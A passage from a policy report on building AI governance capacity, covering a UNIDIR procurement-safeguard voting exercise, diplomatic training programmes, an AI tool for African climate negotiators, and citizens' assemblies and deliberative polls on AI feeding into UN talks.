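|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17 | 18 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| Audits by an independent body | 2 | 1 | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Full access to training data and test records | 17 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Tools for investigating incidents | 7 | 11 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
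| Supplier responsible for reliability | 21 | 19 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Supplier must disclose new weaknesses | 6 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Probable number of voters | 43 | 32 | 11 | 9 | 23 |

Afina publishes only percentages, but the probable number of voters can be worked out from them. Every Latin American and Caribbean figure for the software is a multiple of one twenty-seventh, which suggests 27 votes, or nine people with three votes each. Applying the same method to the other regions gives a total of fewer than 120 people. One vote in the New York meeting moved a percentage by almost four points, so most of the smaller differences are not meaningful. The European and North American column adds up to only 93 per cent in the original data, so at least one of its figures is wrong.

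The regional difference over maintenance is probably real because it appeared in all three purchases. The option of taking over maintenance from the supplier received 15 to 17 per cent of the African votes and 12 to 15 per cent of those from West Asia and the Middle East, but only about 3 per cent in Europe and North America. Participants in Islamabad explained that government agencies do much of the region's research, and that they feared outside interference with their systems. Afina suggests that Europeans and North Americans are used to partnerships with private companies. Their suppliers are also more likely to be within reach of their own courts, which makes a handover less urgent.

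### What a scenario can reveal

A declaration can include every good principle because the governments that endorse it don't have to say which ones they would give up if time were short. The A Coruña text, for example, has 20. Participants in the exercise had to choose because they had two months and three votes.

Every region had named compliance with international law as a priority, but the votes on legal reviews showed a regional difference that those statements had not revealed. For the decision-support software, which could influence whom an army attacks, legal reviews received between 16 and 19 per cent of the votes in every region. For electronic warfare, they received 23 per cent in Europe and North America but 3 per cent, probably two votes out of 66, in West Asia and the Middle East.

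A low vote need not mean rejection, though. Some participants pointed out that a state has to obey the law whatever it buys, so voters might have used their votes on safeguards that the law does not already require. The voters also included people from companies and universities, and Afina warns that the results do not represent regional positions.

The exercise also made participants consider what their governments could manage. Many wanted complete control of maintenance, but most of them said their countries lacked the staff and technical skill to maintain such advanced systems. An independent audit would supply some of the missing expertise, but participants worried about showing military secrets to an outsider. They suggested vetting the auditors or giving the job to a parliamentary body.

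In the second part, which the Geneva meeting skipped for lack of time, participants reviewed an incident in which an AI system worked as instructed but had unintended effects, and then malfunctioned. They discussed when to suspend the system, who should investigate and what to tell neighbouring states. They noticed that a buyer in the Global South might have no legal way to claim compensation from a foreign supplier unless the contract provided one. They also asked what a "success rate" on a commander's screen would measure, and whether the screen would show that civilians were present. A diplomat who has worked through these questions should find it easier to recognise a vague treaty clause, although nobody has tested this.

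### Courses and webinars

Other programmes aim to teach, such as the Military AI, Peace and Security Dialogues, a series of discussions that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) has organised with South Korean funding. According to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, two webinars in March 2025 drew 205 and 187 people, half of them from member states, and 33 delegates met in person in July.

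Another webinar, in May 2026, dealt with vocabulary to prepare states for the June exchanges in Geneva and drew more than 160 people. As Richard (2026) summarises in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI*, engineers use "accuracy" to mean the percentage of correct answers a model gives on a particular set of test data. "Predictability", which matters more in the talks on autonomous weapons, means being able to anticipate how a weapon will behave in all the circumstances where an army might use it. A program could correctly identify 95 per cent of the vehicles in its test photographs and still behave unpredictably in smoke or snow. A delegate who confuses the two terms might accept a test score as proof that a weapon is under control.

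Several of the speakers also complained that most discussions assume armies will use AI, and leave little room to conclude that it is the wrong tool. UNIDIR's exercise has the same weakness, since none of its ten safeguards was cancelling the purchase.

Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations, teaches smaller groups. In December 2025 it gave a four-day online course to diplomats and officials from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes sessions on the rules for civilian and military AI, on disinformation, and on how diplomats can use AI in their work. In groups, the participants analysed the most pressing AI risks for their institutions, assessed what existing international rules offered, and looked for practical ways to reduce the risks. Four days is long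 compared with the training at many foreign ministries, which cover AI in a single lecture. Clingendael praises the lively discussions but does not report any test of what the participants learned.

The ITU's AI Skills Coalition works on a much larger scale. ITU aimed to teach AI skills to at least 10,000 people by the end of 2025, and the coalition has brought together more than 40 partners and over 60 training opportunities. Much of this training is for the general public rather than the officials who negotiate treaties. ITU reports that one partner, AI Academy Asia, has trained more than 2,100 educators, teachers and students.

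ITU (2026) scheduled a five-day, EU-funded course on AI governance in Geneva for September 2026. It is more relevant to officials because it is meant for policymakers and regulators. The ITU's training centres have taught digital subjects since 2023, and ITU (2026) expected them to reach 5,000 certified learners during the year, mostly policymakers from developing countries. Across some 130 developing countries, that would be fewer than 40 people per country for all digital subjects, including many who have nothing to do with AI.

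### An AI assistant for nine African delegations

Small delegations may also get help from AI. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI tool at the UN's climate offices in Bonn. Climate talks can include more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents, far more than a small team can read. The tool gave the negotiators structured questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and summarised their contributions, so that they could compare priorities and find common ground before the talks.

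The World Economic Forum article *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that coordination time fell by 60 per cent and empathy rose by 35 per cent. In feedback after the sessions, 91 per cent of participants said they had uncovered insights they would otherwise have missed. The founders of ComplexChaos, the start-up that ran the trial with the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations, wrote the article.

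The founders do not say how many negotiators took part, so 91 per cent could mean ten people out of 11. They also do not explain how they measured empathy or what they compared the coordination time with. The trial had no control group, such as negotiators who spent the same hours preparing with a human facilitator. Bringing nine delegations together early might have produced much of the benefit without any AI. A Ghanaian participant said the tool helped people understand others' perspectives. That is plausible and valuable, but the trial did not test whether any country got more of what it wanted in later talks.

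The tool would also be harder to use in negotiations about AI. ComplexChaos uses OpenAI's models, and an African group preparing its position on regulating frontier developers might not want to share that position with a tool that relies on one of them. Delegates would also find it hard to notice if a summary played down criticism of OpenAI. Running an open model on the delegations' own computers would avoid part of this problem, but somebody would have to pay for it and maintain it.

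### The proposed global fund

In 2024 the UN advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to help poorer countries gain access to computing power, data and skills. Governments, companies and others would contribute money or services such as computing time. The fund was still a proposal when the Global Dialogue met in July 2026.

A fund could make training for officials steadier as well as larger. After its 2025 series ended, UNODA had to look for money for the 2026 one, and South Korea paid again. But the proposal mainly concerns the ability to develop and use AI, and a country could receive computing power and still have no diplomat who can judge a safety test.

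### Did knowledge, positions or signatures change?

There is no good evidence that these programmes improved knowledge. The accounts by UNIDIR, UNODA and Clingendael do not report testing participants before and after. UNIDIR could easily have asked people to vote on the ten safeguards at the start of the exercise as well as at the end, and given them a few factual questions. Comparing the results with those of officials on a waiting list would have shown whether the exercise caused any change.

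The evidence on national policy is better. Afina reports that many African strategies on AI appeared in 2024 and 2025, and that participants in Nairobi attributed this to the earlier consultations. Officials elsewhere said that the REAIM texts had influenced their military guidelines. These statements deserve some weight because the officials know what happened in their ministries, but they were speaking at meetings that REAIM's organisers had convened. The African Union also adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and some of the national strategies would surely have appeared anyway.

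South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported 61 signatures for the 2024 text, but the 2026 text received only 45, despite the five consultations. The 2026 signatories listed by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs include 31 members of the Council of Europe, but only four African states (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal), three from Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and Panama) and five from Asia (Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea). Kenya and Pakistan had hosted consultations, although governments that offer to host are likely to be supporters already.

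This does not show that the consultations failed, because quarrels between the United States and Europe put some governments off, and the text might have had even fewer signatures without the meetings. But the consultations did not remove every objection. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the 2026 text omits the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, probably because nuclear-armed states did not want conditions. The text's first paragraph (REAIM, 2026) also still presents the benefits of military AI before its risks, though many Latin American and Caribbean states had wanted the reverse.

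Better preparation could even reduce the number of signatures, because a government that understands what a text requires may have good reason to refuse it. Many officials at the consultations wanted REAIM to move from general principles to practical measures. But Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were then uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, as Dawn reports.

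### Who pays, who stays and who decides

Sponsors can influence what officials learn, since even an accurate course can leave out questions that are awkward for its sponsor. South Korea pays for UNODA's dialogues and, with Spain, paid for UNIDIR's study of the consultations. It also helped found REAIM, and Korean companies promoted their military AI products to visitors at the 2024 Seoul summit. Microsoft supports the UNIDIR programme that ran the consultations, and Amazon's cloud business is a founding contributor to the ITU coalition.

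So far, there is little sign that sponsors have silenced criticism. At the webinar in May 2026, which South Korea supported, speakers criticised the "fabricated urgency" that leads armies to cut corners on testing, and complained that companies increasingly drive the checking of their own products. *Benchmark I*, by Afina and Mannsperger, reports the opposite complaint from an official in Singapore's defence ministry, who said at a UNIDIR conference in 2025 that many programmes dwell on risks and sometimes lean towards bans. The official wanted states to weigh opportunities as well as risks, using knowledge they had developed themselves instead of outside conclusions. Paying local universities to design the courses would address both complaints better than asking foreign sponsors to be neutral.

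Staff turnover is a more practical problem. Officials told UNIDIR that the people responsible for military AI change regularly, and that governments find it hard to commit to anything without institutional memory. If a third of these officials changed jobs each year, fewer than half of those trained would still be in the same post two years later. Some of their knowledge would stay in the ministry, but the next summit might need a new round of training. Participants suggested training local trainers and setting up a permanent contact point for REAIM. A written national policy also remains in place when its author leaves, which is another reason to count the new African strategies as progress.

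The most serious objection to training is that it can become a substitute for influence. A powerful state can offer a course more easily than it can share control over a draft. The governments that first saw the 2024 text at the summit needed to receive it earlier, and training in AI would not have solved that problem.

Understanding a product also does little to help a buyer who cannot change the terms of sale. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, argues that states need practical tools as well as workshops, including model contract clauses and the right to audit a supplier. Without these tools, a state may think it is acquiring AI when it is actually becoming dependent on a foreign company that can alter the system remotely.

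In the exercise, four of the five regions gave between 13 and 17 per cent of their votes on the decision-support software to full access to the supplier's training data and test records. The figure was 3 per cent in Europe and North America, where many of the suppliers are. Governments in the other four regions could make this access a common condition of purchase, which suppliers would find harder to refuse than a request from one small buyer.

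## What changes when citizens learn about AI and discuss it before giving a view?

Organisers of courses for officials rarely test what their students have learned. Researchers who bring citizens together to discuss AI have done better, because one of their two main methods requires asking participants the same questions before and after. Both methods try to find out what people would think about a subject after learning about it and debating it with others, which an ordinary opinion survey cannot do.

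### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror a population. They hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, held one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it worked.

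The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. The organisers wrote to each, asking the recipient to fill in a questionnaire about AI and to say whether they could spare four days. They received 734 answers, and 177 people volunteered. The organisers then set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and ran a weighted lottery that gave volunteers from underrepresented groups a better chance. They drew replacements for people who dropped out until they had 40 members, who met over two weekends:

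1. On the first day, the members agreed on rules for their discussions. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and data security with them.
2. On the second day, they questioned Salathé and another expert, then worked in groups on their hopes and concerns. A vote left them with eight clusters of issues.
3. On the third day, they reduced the eight clusters to five issues and split into five groups, each of which wrote objectives for one issue.
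4. On the fourth day, the groups drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and edited the final wording together on a large screen.

The result was 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for works made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime.

### How a deliberative poll works

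A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method. The best-documented example on AI is a 2023 poll on how chatbots should behave, which the lab ran with Meta. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results.

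The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part in a weekend of video discussions. YouGov divided them into a group that it invited and a control group that would only answer the survey twice. Participants received the arguments for and against each proposal, discussed the proposals in small groups, and agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. Then they answered the survey again. In the end, there were 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control groups.

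The control group matters because people change their answers even when nothing has happened to them. In Brazil, participants' average support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the same period, support in the control group rose by 0.09. The estimated effect of the event is therefore

−1.06 − 0.09 = −1.15

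*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same poll to measure how much the order of people from least to most favourable to a proposal changed. The figures imply that, for any two people in the control groups, the one who was more favourable the first time was still more favourable the second time in about 69 per cent of cases, compared with about 66 per cent among participants. Deliberation changed the order more than simply asking twice did on 41 of 44 questions, but most of the change would have happened anyway.

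### What the two methods can show

An assembly shows what a varied group of citizens recommends, in its own words, after several days of work, but it is a poor guide to how many people in the country would agree. Even if the 40 Swiss members had been a random sample, a result of 50 per cent among them could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low for the population. EPFL also had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the assembly from that of two weeks of news about AI.

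A deliberative poll produces better numerical data but gives participants less freedom, since they rate proposals that the organisers wrote. Its control group shows the effect of the whole weekend, but not whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants caused it. Both methods also show what the public might think if it had studied AI, which most people will never spend a weekend doing. A government can use the results to learn which policies people support after examining them, but not to predict how the public will vote.

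The table lists the main events on AI and leaves out two polls on wearable devices. The events before 2025 dealt with older AI systems, so they are now of historical interest.

| Event | Date | Where | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on chatbots | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | 1,108 |
| Poll on AI agents | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Türkiye | 887 | 1,033 |
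| Poll on rules for automated decisions | October 2025 | United States, with a separate sample from Colorado | 202 and 52 | 273 and 67 |
| Poll on AI agents | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Not given |
| Citizens' assembly | November 2025 | French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | None |

The 2024 figures come from Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October 2025 poll about a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring, health care and housing.

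### Did people learn?

Participants learned something in 2023, though less than one might expect from a weekend of study. The survey had five factual questions about chatbots, and the briefing material contained all the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the question about what it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" (states something false as if it were true), and the average for all five questions.

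| Country | Hallucination, before | Hallucination, after | All five, before | All five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 25 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Germany | 40 | 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Spain | 29 | 46 | 35 | 45 |
| United States | 34 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

Even after the event, only between 21 and 41 per cent of participants in each country knew what kind of data companies use to train language models. Brazilians started with the lowest average score and gained the least. Their gap with the Americans grew from about 11 percentage points to 17, and their score on how chatbots work fell slightly. This is discouraging if the aim is to reduce uneven understanding between countries. The reason is not clear from the published figures, but Brazilian participants may have had less time for the briefing, or the Portuguese material may have been harder to follow.

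The true gains may also be smaller than they look. Chang and colleagues do not compare these scores with the control groups' scores, and people who have seen a question once may look up the answer. They found that scores rose as fewer people chose "don't know", and they take this to mean that participants gained new knowledge instead of correcting false beliefs. But people who start guessing instead of choosing "don't know" will also get more answers right.

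The 2024 poll in five middle- and high-income countries had a similar result. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still found the more technical ones, such as hallucinations, difficult. The Swiss members spent longer learning than any other group in the table, but how much they learned is unknown because EPFL does not report any test of knowledge.

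### Which opinions moved?

Participants generally came away with a better opinion of AI. In 2023 the share who thought it has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country, to 82 per cent in Brazil, 75 per cent in Spain, 61 per cent in Germany and 54 per cent in the United States. This share also rose considerably in several of the five countries in 2024. The Swiss members said in an exit survey, which 39 of the 40 completed, that they viewed AI more favourably than before.

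This seems to contradict the finding by Tully and colleagues that people who know less about AI are more open to using it. But that study compared people who knew different amounts, while these results cover the same people over a short time. The events also got people to try AI. In Türkiye, for instance, the share who had used AI tools rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent, and using the tools may have improved their opinion as much as anything they learned.

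At the same time, participants became stricter about the conditions for using AI. In all four countries in 2023, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell more among participants than in the control group, and the difference was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. Support rose for letting chatbots use past conversations if the user knew and could delete them, most of all in Spain, where the gain over the control group was almost a full point. In 2024, participants again preferred to actively choose what an AI agent remembers. Similarly, members of the Swiss assembly came to view AI more favorably but still proposed a levy on its providers and an independent body to audit its ethics.

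Most opinions changed very little. In the 2023 poll, 30 of the 144 comparisons between participants and the control group (36 proposals in four countries) show a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about seven. Americans changed their minds significantly on only four of the 36 proposals. Fishkin's colleagues argue that an opinion people still hold after a weekend of counterarguments is also worth knowing, which is fair if participants heard the best counterarguments.

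Learning did not always shift opinions in the same direction. In 2023, the statement that chatbots will make people feel less lonely gained approval in all four countries, while in 2024 a similar statement about AI lost approval. The wording, the countries and the technology had all changed between the two years.

The November 2025 results are harder to interpret. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these with safeguards such as final approval by the user. It gives no figures for participants' views before the discussion, so it is unclear how much the discussion contributed.

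### Did countries move closer together?

The averages published for the 2023 poll give a rough measure of how far countries differed. Among participants, the gap between the most and least favourable countries averaged 1.12 points across the 36 proposals before the event and 0.97 afterwards, narrowing on 24 of them. In the control groups, the average gap grew slightly, from 0.87 to 0.92.

Deliberation may have brought the countries a little closer. But the participants started further apart than the control groups and finished about as far apart as them, which could also happen if part of the initial gap was due to chance. Some differences hardly changed. Brazilians went from 7.0 to 6.7 and Germans from 4.0 to 3.9 on whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers, so a rule on personal data that suited one country would still be unpopular in the other.

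Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement among individuals rather than between national averages. Among the 2023 participants, it shrank on 40 of 44 questions, by a median of 9 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the control groups. In a 2022 poll of 6,342 participants in 32 countries, however, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions. That poll was about virtual worlds, so it is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that informed discussion can increase disagreement.

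Evidence from India and the United States is also mixed. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones, and wanted agents to ask about their preferences instead of inferring them from location or language. However, a negotiator could use this shared preference for cultural adaptation to argue against common standards. In separate polls of 300 Americans and 250 Indians on AI wearables such as smart glasses, both groups wanted control over when the devices collect data but differed on who should make the rules. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* describes Americans as consistently favouring individual choice, while Indians slightly preferred government rules for public places.

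In the polls of 2023 and 2024, each country held its own event in its own language, so a Brazilian could not hear why a German objected to a proposal. Groups that mix nationalities are possible. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies points to a Global Citizens' Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery, who spent more than 40 hours learning about climate policy before making recommendations. Davies, who wants the UN's Global Dialogue to have a permanent track for citizens, also mentions a coalition that plans a deliberative poll on AI in more than 100 countries. If that poll uses mixed groups, it could test whether contact across borders does more than separate national events.

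### A survey of 70 countries

The widest regular exercise is the Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Every other month, an AI-based online interface asks people about one subject, such as AI agents, and collects their answers and reasons. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that an eighth round, on how to share the wealth that AI produces, reached 1,041 people in 64 countries.

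The project calls the Global Dialogues rounds deliberation, but they lack most of what a deliberative poll requires. Each round records people's views once. It does not survey the same people again after a balanced briefing and discussion, and it has no control group. The rounds therefore cannot show whether participants learned anything or whether learning changed their opinions.

They can show how opinion across the world changes from month to month, and they reach countries that no deliberative poll on AI has covered. They are less useful for comparing countries, because 1,041 people in 64 countries is about 16 per country. People without an internet connection cannot take part.

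### Who chooses the evidence?

Whoever runs an event decides what its members read and whom they hear. In Switzerland, EPFL organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and employed the professor who introduced members to AI. One of the 20 proposals then asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. The members may well have reached that view without prompting, since 57 per cent of respondents to the earlier questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while only 10 per cent trusted technology companies to do so.

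In the organisers' favour, a separate association, Demoscan, designed the process, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The rating is weak evidence of balance, though, because even members who can notice a speaker pushing an opinion can hardly notice an argument that nobody presented.

Companies have an even clearer interest. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, according to a notice in The Living Library about a study by Malkin and Alnemr. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the November 2025 poll. Academics and non-profit groups checked its briefing material, and some answered participants' questions, which helps guard against slanted facts.

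Learning and discussion are less of a safeguard against a narrow agenda. All 36 proposals in the 2023 poll are about how a chatbot should treat its users, and none is about taxing its developer or requiring a licence before release. The Swiss members could write whatever they liked and asked for a levy. A government that relied only on company-sponsored polls would not have learned that citizens might want one.

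*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some evidence on how much the briefing matters. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models for about ten minutes, most of them about policy proposals that earlier Stanford polls had covered. On average, the opinions of people who discussed the proposals moved in similar directions to those of the polls' participants, while the opinions of a control group that talked to the models about travel did not.

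People who got their information from a different source therefore moved in broadly the same direction, which suggests that Stanford's briefings did not create the result by themselves. The models could share the briefing writers' assumptions, though. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but stayed about the same after people talked to a model. One possible reason is that a chatbot supplies arguments but not a person who disagrees with you, although a weekend poll and a ten-minute conversation differ in many other ways.

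### Who speaks, and who stays silent?

Educated and confident people may do most of the talking. The software that runs Stanford's small groups is designed to prevent this by queuing speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds, and nudging people who have not volunteered to speak. Even so, in a 2021 event with 38 American colleges and universities, an average of 28 per cent of a group said nothing on a given proposal.

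Goyal and colleagues compared what people said in 116 of these groups with how opinions changed. In groups whose speakers were more supportive of a proposal, average opinion moved further in its favour, as did the opinions of members who said nothing. The association was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no clear difference. The speakers may not have caused the change, since the briefing could have influenced both what they said and how opinions moved. If they did cause it, a few talkative people could sway everyone else, and a good story might sway them as much as good evidence.

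In 2023, the gaps in views between education groups mostly stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring, because less educated participants would be expected to move towards the views of more educated ones if the latter dominated. But the groups are too small to settle the matter. Only four of the 414 Spanish participants and 11 of the 393 Americans had no more than primary education, so the poll provides almost no evidence about how such people fare in a discussion of AI, although they are a large part of the public in many countries.

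### Who turns up?

Most people invited to take part decline. In Switzerland, invitations sent to 7,000 addresses drew 177 volunteers (2.5 per cent). EPFL suspects that the technical subject put off people who did not feel familiar enough with AI, which would exclude those with the most to learn. Volunteers were also more likely than other respondents to have a university education (49 against 44 per cent) and less likely to place themselves on the far right of the political scale (7 against 11 per cent).

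The weighted lottery corrected part of this and overcorrected for education, since 38 per cent of the final members had a degree. But a lottery can only balance characteristics that the organisers measure. They did not set a target for interest in politics, and the members were unusually regular voters.

The 2023 poll had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Of the people YouGov surveyed, 9.4 per cent took part. About 60 per cent of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they were probably keener on technology than the general public.

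Drawing the control group from the same pool of interested people partly corrects for participants' keenness. However, 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey, compared with only 39 per cent of those invited to the event, and people who spend a weekend at an event may differ from people who only fill in a survey. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. In an Indian poll on AI, summarised in Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, only 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the final survey.

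Given these numbers, the results describe what willing people think after deliberating. These people are still a wider group than the officials, companies and campaigners who usually speak about AI at international meetings, and organisers could broaden the group by paying participants more, offering childcare or visiting people who ignore a letter.

### Translation and time

Each country in the 2023 and 2024 polls used its own languages, so interpreters could not distort the conversation, but comparing countries still depends on translation. A proposal that chatbots should be "humanlike" could sound friendlier in Portuguese than in German, which could explain some of the gap between Brazil and Germany. In the Swiss process, members approved only the French text of their proposals, and the organisers warn in their report that the English version is a translation. A global assembly could not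 avoid the problem this way, because most of its members would have to approve a text they had read in translation.

Changes in opinion may also fade. When the organisers of a 2021 American poll on climate and energy were asked whether people return to their old opinions once back in their usual surroundings, the answer was "They do what you say to some degree," according to Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*. The 2023 poll on chatbots surveyed people after the event, with no later follow-up reported. A third survey of both groups six months later would show how much of the change remained.

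If a government wants advice, it matters less whether the effects of learning and deliberation last, because it needs to know what people concluded while the arguments were fresh. If the purpose is to raise AI literacy, fading would defeat it. What participants learn also goes out of date. Participants in October 2023 learned about chatbots that answered questions, and a year later the next poll already had to explain agents that act on a user's behalf.

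## How can citizens' conclusions reach international negotiations?

A national government that commissions a citizens' assembly can decide beforehand which ministry will answer the recommendations. International talks on AI have no obvious equivalent. The UN's Global Dialogue makes no rules, so recommendations sent there can at best influence a summary. In the talks on autonomous weapons, a state or the chair would have to take them up. Campaigners for public deliberation want "docking points", which are places in an official process where officials make time to hear citizens' conclusions and engage with them.

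### Five designs from 2024

Much of the current campaign stems from a September 2024 options report by Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and its partners Iswe and Kiito. Connected by Data's research director, Davies (2024), presented the report as five practical proposals in *OpenGovHub discussion*. The table lists the most likely recipients, but none has agreed to the role.

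| Design | What citizens would do | Who would receive the result | What the recipient would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and scientific reports | Follow an official meeting or read an assessment, then comment on it | The host government or the report's authors | Let citizens question experts, and answer their comments |
| Independent global assembly | Meet as one group drawn by lottery from across the world, and write recommendations | Any government or forum willing to do so | Promise a reply before knowing what the assembly will recommend |
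| Distributed local dialogues | Discuss common questions in their own communities | The forum that set the questions | Set the questions early and make time for the combined results |
| Online collective input | Give their views through software | Officials or companies drafting a text | Decide what a pattern of opinion means for the wording |
| Body that commissions deliberation | Join the events that the body pays for | The forum that asked for advice | Ask before it starts drafting, and report what it did with the answer |

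The first design was tried during the Bletchley summit of 2023, when Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI, a small group chosen by lottery. According to Davies, its members spent four days following webcasts and fringe events, questioned experts who had taken part in the summit, and wrote recommendations. They met the experts at a side event, so no government had to reply.

An independent assembly can raise whatever its members think important, as the Swiss assembly did when it proposed a levy on AI providers, but there may be no forum expecting its conclusions. A forum that commissions a deliberation has a reason to read the result, but it also chooses the question. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, also mention citizen rapporteurs, who would sit in on officials’ discussions. Of the three approaches, this would put citizens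 closest to the negotiators, though a few rapporteurs among 163 delegations would be easy to overlook.

### The Citizens Track

The main proposal of 2026 combines local dialogues with docking points in the Global Dialogue. Davies and three colleagues published the white paper *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* as the Dialogue opened on 6 July. It asks leaders to commit to these docking points, funders to pay for community assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global talks, and practitioners to produce good shared material for the discussions.

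Davies had made more specific requests in a written submission that spring:

- The Scientific Panel should address gaps in the evidence on public attitudes to AI.
- The Dialogue should name the questions that most need public discussion, and invite communities to hold assemblies that report to the 2027 session.
- Affected communities should help to monitor whatever commitments come out of the process.
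- Citizens taking part in local events during the Dialogue should be able to question experts there by video.

None of this requires a treaty, and publishing a list of questions would cost almost nothing. Connected by Data already asked for such a list at a consultation in March, as its *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) records.

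The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a case book of more than 80 participatory and deliberative processes on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. These processes asked different questions in different ways, so an official who wanted to know what citizens think about testing frontier models could not simply add the results together. A separate review of over 320 pieces of evidence on public attitudes, which Davies and Colom cite, also found mixed quality and gaps on marginalised groups. Results would be easier to combine if the people who will use them set common questions in advance.

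### What the co-chairs took up

The four areas of emerging agreement in the co-chairs' summary do not include a citizens' track. The closest is the fourth, stronger "multistakeholder engagement". At the UN that phrase normally covers companies, universities and civil society organisations, so a government could satisfy it without hearing from anyone chosen by lottery. According to the summary, countries also need capacity as well as access to AI. Davies had argued something similar, as had many governments, but he meant the capacity of ordinary people to decide whether to use AI at all.

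Davies had hoped the track would form part of a "Dialogue of Dialogues", an idea that did come out of Geneva. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes it as a way to link existing governance initiatives, make technical systems work together, develop shared safety baselines and build capacity. Citizens' assemblies could be among the initiatives it links, but someone with authority over the programme would have to decide to include them.

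Two days after the Dialogue opened, its co-chairs acknowledged at a day of meetings in the UN's Geneva headquarters that the process had not yet reached some voices. The day ended with a session on the Citizens Track. Of the 180 people who attended that day, 70 came from civil society and 19 from governments, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The campaign was therefore speaking to far more people who could help it hold assemblies than people who would have to receive the results.

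At the end of July the next steps still had no dedicated budget, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026). The organisers were designing a small delivery unit and hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue. By September they were working on a toolkit for those assemblies. According to the UN's page for the 2027 Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its new co-chairs on 16 October.

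The May session leaves five months to hold the assemblies, translate their conclusions and combine them. The Scientific Panel's first full report is due for the same session, so most groups will have to work from the preliminary report of July or without any report. Switzerland may be the more promising host. Its foreign ministry helped to fund the white paper, and Geneva will hold the next AI summit in 2027. As host, the Swiss government will have more control over the summit's agenda than any co-chair has over that of a UN meeting.

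### The Paris coalition's 10,000 citizens

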